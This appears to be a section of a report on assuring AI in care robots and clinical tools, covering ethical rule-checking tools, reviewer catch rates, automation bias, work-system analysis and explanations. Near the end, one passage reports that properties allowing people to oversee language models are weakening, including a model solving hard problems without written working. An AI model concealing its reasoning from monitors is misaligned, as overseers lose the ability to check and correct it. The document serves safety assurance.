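The same kind of choice comes up in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses LEGOS-SLEEC to find a conflict that arises when a patient's consent changes while the system is tracking them outdoors. The patient no longer consents to the tracking, but the system cannot do its job without it. The tool identifies the conflicting rules, and people then have to decide whether the patient should go unmonitored.

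### The user who cannot answer

ALMI's fall rule has a more serious fault. It forbids the robot from calling for help without the user's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give, even though that person may need help most. The ban ends after four minutes, but nothing then requires the robot to call. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect this over-restriction if someone has specified that the robot should be able to call for help when the user is unresponsive.

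Under the revised rule, the ban applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. If the user does not respond, the robot must call within four minutes. To apply this rule, ALMI needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained model to check for a response.

The team then has to go back to the list of capabilities and consider what else the new one introduces, such as a microphone that is always listening. If the stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, or the robot would need something too expensive to build, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a good outcome because it prevents people from deploying a robot that could violate the norms.

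### Checking a design against the rules

Even if the rules don't contradict each other, a robot can still break them. To check for this, engineers draw its control software as a diagram in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. The York tools translate the diagram into the same process algebra as the rules, and the model checker looks for any sequence of events that the design allows but a rule forbids.

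Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design that puts the robot's current task ahead of emergencies. The model checker finds a sequence in which the robot tells the user that it is mealtime and starts to fetch ingredients. The user then falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to get the user's assent and call for help. The call comes after five minutes, but the rule allows only four. Engineers who tested falls only while the robot was idle would have missed this violation.

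A failed check does not show whether the design or the requirement is wrong. The dressing robot in Getir Yaman and colleagues' study had one minute to call support after a fall. A separate rule gave a user who had abandoned dressing two minutes to agree to try again before the robot called support. Model checking showed that both rules could apply at once and that the design could not satisfy both. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict. Relaxing it removed the violation, but someone who has fallen may now wait longer for help.

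### How well the tools work

Four small trials have evaluated the tools, and two of them examined how to make the results easier to understand. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) compared an improved version of that tool with an earlier one. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) added a language model that explains conflicts in everyday language and suggests repairs.

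| Trial | Who took part | What they worked on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers | 233 rules for nine systems | 68 genuine problems and six false alarms |
| Getir Yaman and colleagues | Five experts, mostly in ethics, law and psychology | 38 rules for a firefighting drone and a dressing robot | 11 conflicting pairs of rules and 28 redundant pairs, all of them genuine according to the experts |
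| Kolyakov and colleagues | A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor | Problems in the rules for four systems | All four people resolved problems faster with the new version |
| Kleijwegt and colleagues | Two small groups with expertise in law, ethics and psychology | Deliberate faults in the rules for ALMI and a forest drone | In 25 minutes, each group resolved two of four faults without the language model and all four with it |

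The total of 68 problems for Feng and colleagues is the sum of their detailed results. Their abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues give 40 for what appears to be the same exercise. Of the 68, 38 were insufficiencies and 20 were conflicts, so the most common problem was a missing rule. The participants had already reviewed the rules by hand. The conflicts were hard to spot because each depended on particular values of only two or three measures, out of 20 or more.

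Some conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability, not because they disagreed about values. Finding these conflicts is useful, but a shared glossary might have prevented them.

The trials give reasonable evidence that the tools find real faults in rules, including faults that experts overlook, but much less evidence about the rest of the method. The design checks in Getir Yaman and colleagues' study covered only seven rules, because many of the experts' rules involved capabilities that the modelled machines did not have. The designs broke two of the seven. The participants listed for the four trials include no care-robot users, and no trial measured whether a finished robot treated people better. The people who wrote the rules for Feng and colleagues' study were also co-authors of the paper, although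 they worked separately from the tool's developers.

The language-model trial is especially hard to interpret because it involved only two groups, and both used the model before working without it. One group needed the full 25 minutes even with the model's help. A group that is short of time may also accept a repair the model suggests, like the one-minute ban, without discussing what it means for the user.

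Long time limits are also a problem for the York tools, because the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of clock ticks. When the researchers made every deadline in the 21 dressing rules eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. Rules about consent may have to cover many ticks, because a person's consent can last for days or weeks while a robot makes decisions several times a second.

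The method is established enough that *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) offers a tutorial on it, but most of the published examples are still designs or prototypes.

### Proxies, missing rules and unreliable sensors

One objection is that a robot can satisfy a proxy while violating the principle behind it. A user with dementia may refuse help because they do not realise they have broken a hip, or agree to a call only because the robot keeps asking. Since ALMI is for people with cognitive impairments, its developers should expect such cases.

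Defenders of the method can answer that any robot that responds to falls needs some proxy, and that an engineer working alone would choose one without telling anybody. Writing the proxy down lets other people object, for example that an unconscious user cannot assent. This is a good argument for making proxies explicit, but to show that a particular proxy is good enough, the team would need other evidence, such as interviews with users about when they would want the robot to overrule them. The team could then use an ethical assurance case to explain why assent is an adequate proxy for autonomy in this home.

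The semantic gap between intentions and specifications also means the rules will never be complete. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Even with its two exceptions, the curtain rule would make the robot refuse to open the curtains for a calm, undressed user whose window overlooks an empty field.

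The method does not need rules for everything, because the rules only limit the robot's behaviour in particular situations. The check for insufficiency can reveal gaps in the rules, but only for harms that someone has thought to list. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders have no agreed way to decide when a set of rules is sufficient. A team could reduce the problem by asking people outside the group to suggest harms, and by adding rules after incidents and near misses.

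The most important limit for safety is that a successful design check proves something only about a model of the robot. It assumes that the program matches the diagram and that the sensors are right. Suppose ALMI's fall detector misses one fall in 20. The robot will not call for help after those falls, yet it will not have broken the fall rule, because only a detected fall triggers the rule. If the robot mishears "no" as "yes", it can override a refusal while appearing to comply.

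Engineers can address part of this problem by generating the robot's code from the diagram they have checked, which makes the code less likely to differ from the diagram. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes applying the rules while the robot runs, but neither measure corrects a faulty sensor.

Learned components are harder still to check, because engineers cannot draw a large neural network as a simple diagram of states and events. Training the robot on examples of compliance and violation, as Calinescu and colleagues propose, does not remove this difficulty.

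The proof still helps the team decide what else to measure. If the design ensures that the robot always calls within four minutes of detecting a fall, testers can concentrate on how often and how quickly the robot detects falls, and how reliably it interprets the person's answer. The tests would need to include people who mumble and people lying face down, since they may be the least able to correct the robot's mistake.

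## Human oversight as a safety measure

A sepsis tool that recommends the wrong drug does less harm if somebody notices in time. Habli and colleagues observe that designers of partly automated systems have often relied on human oversight as a central protection. Sub-goal 2 in the invented safety case for the sepsis tool was that doctors catch at least nine in ten of the tool's errors before anyone gives the drug. This claim about people needs evidence just as much as a claim about the model does.

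### The reviewer calculation

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 2% of cases and a person reviews all of it. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 0.2% of cases still go wrong. If the reviewer tends to follow the AI and catches only 40%, 1.2% go wrong, six times as many. In general, if the AI errs at rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *c*).

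The developer could try to make up for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors rather than 90% by using a better model, but the model's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.33%. A better model may also make the reviewer less careful. If the developer halves the error rate to 1%, but the reviewer then catches 40% of errors instead of 90%, the rate of uncaught errors triples from 0.2% to 0.6%.

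Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct advice. If an AI has error rate *e*, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *h* of its correct outputs, the total error rate becomes *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*. An AI that errs in 2% of cases gives 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors raises the total error rate if *h* is above about 1.8%.

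A doctor's general accuracy is a poor guide to *c*, because the cases that the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too, and because the doctor sees the AI's wrong answer before deciding.

### Automation bias and the handover problem

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a doctor follows bad advice, for example by giving a vasopressor even though the chart shows high blood pressure. In an error of omission, the doctor fails to act because the tool gave no prompt.

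Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their work and notes that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about. If so, *c* depends on workload as well as the doctor. Some of the bias may also have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert.

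The handover problem arises when a machine passes control to someone who has not been doing the task. Preston and colleagues point out that a driver who is not actively engaged may know too little about the situation to take over. They describe a similar risk for remote supervisors of several automated ships, who can lose track of events, become overloaded and lose their skills. The Tempe operator also faced the handover problem, with almost no warning.

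A claim about handover must therefore include a time limit, for instance that drivers regain control within three seconds in 99% of handovers. The experiments below on wrong advice and loss of skill all come from medicine, where people usually have longer to think, so their results do not apply directly to cars or control rooms.

### How well do people and AI work together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as with the sepsis tool.

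On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

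In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The people must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This complicates safety cases, because a hospital has most reason to buy a tool that outperforms its staff, who may be the least able to check it.

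The same team updated the analysis in October 2026, using only experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). The update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

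AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. In an exploratory analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is some reason to give people their own part of the task instead of only having them check the AI's work.

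Neither meta-analysis measures *c*. People could make the average result slightly worse while catching the few errors that would kill someone. Data on what people do when the AI is wrong would be more useful for a safety case.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Sánchez reports two experiments on breast screening. In one, Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, some of which were deliberately wrong. In the other, researchers tracked the eye movements of NHS readers, including on scans where the AI had missed a cancer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease, before and after they saw an AI's answer with its sources. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*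 (epocrates, 2025) summarises a fourth experiment, in which primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

| Participants | Share right without the AI's error | Share right despite the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | 80–82% | 20% of the least experienced group's ratings, 46% of the most experienced group's |
| 10 breast-screening readers | 71% | 39% |
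| 46 physicians in dermatology | 52% | 34% |
| 20 primary care doctors | Not measured | 25–35%, depending on the draft |

All of these catch rates are far below 90%. The radiologists would miss roughly five to eight times as many of the AI's errors as a reviewer who caught 90% of them.

The figures for the dermatology study are calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. Before seeing its answer, the physicians were right in 48 of those 92 (52%), compared with 73% of the rest, so the AI's errors did fall on cases that people also found harder. After seeing it, they were right in only 31 of the 92. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the AI corrected many more mistakes than it caused. The AI alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions. A hospital that looked only at the physicians' overall accuracy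 would see that the tool helped, but would miss that its doctors were not a reliable check on it.

The numbers from these experiments probably do not apply to everyday practice. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a tool in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Low stakes may make people more careless than they would be at work, and frequent errors may make them more suspicious.

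A larger trial with a realistic error rate is more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The number of AI errors that pathologists failed to catch may be higher, since they might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

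In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. The AI's advice led them to change their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such changes more common, but when they happened, it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

The best evidence for oversight comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Sánchez suggests that this support works because the AI points to a place on the scan, which a radiologist can check quickly. Checking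 a whole diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that oversight is most credible where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### Can training or warnings help?

Physicians trained in the limits of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. After adjustment, this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no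 untrained group, so the training may have helped to some extent.

Warnings look more promising. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI faced a similar task. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. A safety case that relied on the traffic light would need evidence of the light's accuracy, since a green light on a wrong answer could make the doctor trust that answer more.

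To test sub-goal 2, the hospital could plant errors in a simulation with its own staff. If the doctors caught all 29 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors, because doctors who catch only 90% would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. If they missed one, the hospital would need 46 planted errors in total for the same confidence. This assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that the doctors' results are independent. Waiting for 29 real errors would take about 1,450 cases if the tool erred in 2% of them, and would expose patients to every error the doctors missed.

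### Do people lose the skill to check?

A catch rate measured at launch may later fall because of deskilling, in which people become worse at a task when a machine usually does it for them. They then check the machine less effectively, and the hospital has a poorer fallback when the machine breaks down.

The evidence conflicts. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

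*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm fell from 28.3% before the AI period to 27.2% after it for experienced endoscopists, and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% for inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. Six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

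Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would not reassure a hospital much, because its staff would keep using the AI until it failed and then have to work without it.

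### Studying the whole work system

An experiment measures *c* under one set of conditions. Specialists study the work system to find out which conditions matter on a real ward, and three of their methods can contribute directly to a safety case.

The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model divides a work system into people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment, and researchers describe how these elements affect each other. The Welsh ambulance project used it to study an AI platform already piloted in Copenhagen, and its team also drew a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the system. Suppose such a study of an ambulance control room found that alerts appear while call handlers are telling callers how to do chest compressions. The safety requirement might be that the alert must not cover the instructions on the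 handler's screen and must also go to a second member of staff.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes work as linked functions, such as prescribing a drug, setting up a pump and checking the dose. For each function, analysts record its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then ask how each function varies in practice and how small variations could combine. Researchers have applied FRAM to intravenous infusion in intensive care, where nurses' actual work differs from the written procedure.

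In an invented example, a written procedure requires a second nurse to check every dose before a drug pump starts. On a busy night, a nurse may start an urgent drug first and get the check a few minutes later. If designers of an AI-controlled pump relied on the written procedure, the pump might not start, which would delay treatment, or it might treat an unchecked dose as checked. A better requirement would let the pump start an urgent drug within a safe dose limit and make it sound an alarm if nobody confirms the dose within five minutes.

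In system theoretic process analysis (STPA), once analysts have mapped who controls what, they consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The method treats managers as controllers too. On the intensive care unit, one control action is to assign a second doctor to the night shift:

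- The manager assigns nobody, although the unit is full.
- The manager assigns a doctor who has never used the sepsis tool.
- The second doctor arrives after the busiest hours.
- The manager sends the second doctor to another ward while the unit is still full.

Each of these can become a requirement, for instance that a second doctor trained on the tool must be on duty whenever the unit has more than ten patients. The hospital can check this against its rota. In the safety case, the requirement would go under sub-goal 2 as a condition that the catch rate depends on.

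None of the three methods gives a probability. An STPA team can find that understaffing is dangerous, but it needs an experiment or ward records to learn whether *c* falls to 80% or to 40%. The results also depend on whom the analysts talk to and what they notice. One York project, on automated vehicles, used both FRAM and STPA to derive resilience requirements. However, Preston and colleagues' review does not compare the hazards the methods found with those that ordinary engineering reviews would have found.

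### A social factor in the risk equation

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) try to include social factors in the risk calculation. Engineers often describe risk as R = {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}, a set of scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. The paper multiplies this set by a socio-technical alignment factor, STA, which is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that the AI, its operators and the organisation work well together and reduce the risk. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a higher value increases it.

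Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Its warnings let operators act before an automatic emergency shutdown becomes necessary. The engineers then add one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. A conventional analysis would probably show a lower risk, because the AI misses fewer leaks. But Flehmig and colleagues argue that the extra components could also confuse operators who haven't been trained to use them, and so increase the risk.

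This is a sensible warning, but the factor would be hard to measure. STA is supposed to combine scores for technology, people and organisation, based on things such as transparency, competence, trust and safety culture. Flehmig and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the scores, and leave the development of suitable measures to future work. They do say that STA can fall below 1 only if all three areas are well aligned. This rules out a simple average, because scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 would average 0.83 despite the serious weakness in one area. Even with an agreed formula, someone would have to show that a score of 1.5 corresponds to 50% more risk, which would be difficult because serious hydrogen accidents are rare.

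It is also unclear what multiplying a set of scenarios by a number means. Flehmig and colleagues say only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". If STA multiplies the likelihoods, a scenario's probability could rise from 0.6 to 1.2, which is impossible. If it multiplies the consequences, poor training would make every explosion larger, though its main effect may be to make explosions more likely. Multiplying the total expected harm would at least give a meaningful number. But one factor for the whole system cannot show that a change made one scenario safer and another more dangerous, which is the concern in the hydrogen example.

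An ordinary event tree can show this. The figures below are invented, and assume that the automatic shutdown fails 1% of the time when it is needed:

| Design | AI misses the danger | Operators fail to act on a warning | Accidents per 10,000 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 5% | 14.5 |
| Extra components, operators unaffected | 5% | 5% | 9.75 |
| Extra components, operators confused | 5% | 20% | 24 |

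In the last row, 5% of leaks get no warning. Operators fail to act on 20% of the remaining 95%, which is another 19% of all leaks. The shutdown therefore has to work in 24% of leaks, and it fails in 1% of those. The engineers expected the new components to cut accidents by about a third, but accidents rise by about two thirds. The 20% already includes the effect of the operators' confusion, so adding an alignment factor would count it twice.

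The confused operators also make accidents about 2.5 times as common as the engineers expected, which exceeds the maximum STA of 2. If STA is 1 for the reviewer who catches 90% of errors, it must be 6 for the reviewer who catches 40%. An STA of 2 would only double the remaining error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, so the scale could not describe anyone who catches fewer than 80% of errors. All of the catch rates in the table of medical experiments were below 80%.

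Flehmig and colleagues could avoid this by choosing a different reference point. If STA is 1 for a reviewer who catches two thirds of errors, the good reviewer gets 0.3 and the poor one 1.8, a sixfold difference that fits within the scale. But a safety case normally starts from the planned oversight and needs to show what happens if the real oversight is worse. The scale is poorly suited to this because bad alignment can at most double the risk, while good alignment can cut it a hundredfold. Removing the upper limit would fix this, but not the problems of measurement and multiplication.

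Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that their example does not validate the factor. They also acknowledge that the traditional equation can already include social influences, although analysts may overlook them. Their three headings could serve as a checklist for analysts filling in an event tree. Analysts would ask how training, staffing and safety culture affect the chance that operators act on a warning, and then look for evidence about that chance.

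## What explanations of AI outputs can be evidence for

If doctors miss too many of a tool's errors, an obvious remedy is to show them the tool's reasons. A doctor who sees that the sepsis tool recommended a vasopressor because of one odd reading can check that reading. Patients might want the same reasons so that they can challenge a decision, and investigators might want them after an accident. Explainability has become the technical method that people most often expect to serve social ends. McDermid, Jia and colleagues observe in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021) that people seek explanations for broadly ethical purposes.

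An assurance case has to state the purpose of an explanation, because evidence that the explanation helps an engineer may be no evidence that it helps a doctor.

### Four claims that need different evidence

**Developers can find faults.** Models often learn shortcuts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, reports that a model can appear to detect hip fractures while relying on things that merely accompany them. To support the claim, a developer could plant shortcuts in several models and count how many its engineers find with and without explanations.

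Published support is often weaker than this. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a case study of a model that predicts when to take a patient off a ventilator. The researchers in that study judged explanations useful for verifying safety. But *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which explanations failed to reveal spurious correlations.

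**Users can tell when to distrust an output.** Supporting this claim requires an experiment in which some outputs are wrong and a comparison group sees the same outputs without explanations. Researchers have to report how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Suppose the sepsis tool errs in 2% of cases and explanations raise the share of errors doctors catch from 40% to 60%. The explanations do no net good if they also lead doctors to overrule an extra 0.41% of the tool's correct outputs. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) asked clinicians which explanations they find understandable, which helps a designer but cannot show whether clinicians can tell when to distrust an output.

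**Affected people can contest a decision.** To do so, they have to know that an AI was involved and which facts about them it used, and someone with the power to change the decision has to listen. A hospital could test this by giving volunteers sample records, some with planted errors, and counting how many volunteers spot an error and get it corrected.

**Investigators can reconstruct an accident.** This claim depends mostly on records. The NTSB could produce its second-by-second timeline of the Tempe crash because the car had stored what its software detected and planned. For the sepsis tool, the hospital would need to keep the inputs, the model version, the output, what the screen displayed and what the doctor did. If engineers generate an explanation months later from an updated model, they are explaining a different model from the one that produced the output. The best evidence would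 be a rehearsal in which investigators reconstruct a staged failure without being told its cause.

### One patient and four kinds of explanation

Suppose the sepsis tool gives each patient a score and recommends a vasopressor at 65 or above. One patient scores 73. Her recorded blood pressure (the average over each heartbeat) is 58, her heart rate is 100, and her lactate (a chemical that builds up in the blood during sepsis) is 3. But a nurse has lowered her bed without lowering the pressure sensor, so the reading is too low. Her real blood pressure is 85, and she doesn't need the drug. All the figures are invented.

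**Feature importance** divides the score among the inputs. When the method compares her with an average patient on the unit, who scores 50, her blood pressure adds 17 points, her lactate 4 and her heart rate 2. These numbers depend on the comparison. If the method compared her with a typical sepsis patient whose blood pressure was 62, blood pressure would add only 4 points, the same as lactate, and both calculations could be correct. For medical images, feature importance is usually shown as a heatmap of the areas that most affected the output. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows where a model focused but not what it detected there.

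A **counterfactual** describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Here, the tool would not have recommended the drug if her blood pressure had been 67. This gives the doctor a specific number to check, but it describes the tool rather than the patient's body. Counterfactuals are harder to produce for scans, because another model has to generate the altered image, which may not be medically plausible.

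**Example-based explanations** point to similar cases. The screen might show that 17 of the 20 most similar past patients received a vasopressor. This may feel natural to doctors, who also reason from cases. But the tool used the false reading to find those patients, so they match the incorrect data rather than the actual patient. Past doctors may also have treated some of them badly.

An **inherently interpretable model** is simple enough for people to follow directly. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) contrasts such models with post-hoc methods, which explain a complex model from the outside. An interpretable sepsis tool might simply calculate:

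score = 50 + (75 − blood pressure) + 4 × (lactate − 2) + 0.2 × (heart rate − 90)

A doctor who suspects the sensor is wrong can measure the pressure with an arm cuff, put the reading of 85 into the formula and get 46, well below the threshold. A simple model is not necessarily less accurate. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) gives the example of a stroke prediction model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine learning algorithms and was as easy to interpret as the scoring systems doctors already used. Whether this is possible for a given task has to be tested, and it is probably harder for scans than for a short list of measurements.

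### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Nicolson and colleagues define faithfulness as how well an explanation matches the causal behaviour of the model. Engineers can test it without doctors. If low blood pressure really added 17 points to the score, replacing the reading with the average should lower the score by 17. Some popular methods fail even a basic test of faithfulness. Researchers have found that many heatmap methods produce explanations that do not depend on the underlying model.

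An explanation is useful if it improves someone's decision. Even a faithful explanation can do harm, as in the case of the patient with the misplaced sensor. The tool did recommend the drug because of a low blood pressure reading, and low blood pressure is a textbook reason for giving it. A tired doctor who might have questioned the recommendation alone could find this explanation convincing.

An unfaithful explanation can also help. For example, a badly made tool might display "low blood pressure" beside every vasopressor recommendation, whatever produced it. A doctor who reads this, checks the monitor and notices a problem with the sensor will make the right decision because of the explanation.

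A hospital could reasonably accept somewhat unfaithful explanations if an experiment showed that doctors made better decisions with them. An engineer looking for faults could not accept them, because they would point to the wrong part of the model. An investigator would have the same problem, and a patient might spend months disputing a fact that had made no difference to the output.

A safety case should treat the reasoning that a language model writes out only as a clue to how the model reached its output. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about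 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

### What explanations do to decisions

Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited participants between April 2022 and January 2023, so the experiment does not cover the language models that doctors use today. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely each of three possible causes was. Half of the clinicians saw only an AI's ratings, while the other half also saw an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes this explanation as a heatmap.

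Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Explanations therefore seemed to reduce the loss by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from a 2.7-point decrease in accuracy to a 7.2-point increase. The experiment did not find that explanations protect doctors from bad AI, but it did not rule out a fairly large benefit either, so it does not prove that they offer no protection, although it is often cited as proof of this.

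Later studies used other kinds of explanation. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) built a system that names the features a dermatologist would look for and marks them on the image (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). Nicolson and colleagues tested example-based explanations on ten clinicians estimating foetal age from ultrasound images. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of neurosurgeons who saw heatmaps on brain scans.

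| Participants | Without AI | With AI only | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 dermatologists | Not reported | 79.9% right | 82.7% right |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% right | 87.7% right | 88.5% right (not a significant gain) |
| 10 clinicians estimating foetal age | Wrong by 23.5 days on average | Wrong by 15.7 days | Wrong by 14.3 days (not a significant gain) |

The dermatology result is the most favourable, but it is small. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so 2.8 points is less than half an image per person. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The dermatologists also judged every image with plain AI first, then again with explanations. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but their evidence comes from radiology. Even a dermatologist who did not remember the images would have had more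 practice at the task the second time.

Explanations also came last in the other two studies, so practice should have made them look better than they were. Even so, neither study found a significant gain from them. In both, most of the improvement came from the AI's answer.

The effect of explanations varied widely among Nicolson and colleagues' ten clinicians. Some did worse with explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the clinicians' experience, predicted who would benefit. The clinicians were slightly more confident with explanations, but not significantly better at following the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignoring it when it was less accurate. Even with explanations, they did worse than the model alone, which was wrong by 9.4 days on average. However, they don't estimate age by eye in their normal work, so they might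 respond differently in a familiar task.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count ignores the size of each effect, and some of the six studies that found no change may have been too small to detect one. Almost all of the evidence comes from surveys and simulations, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

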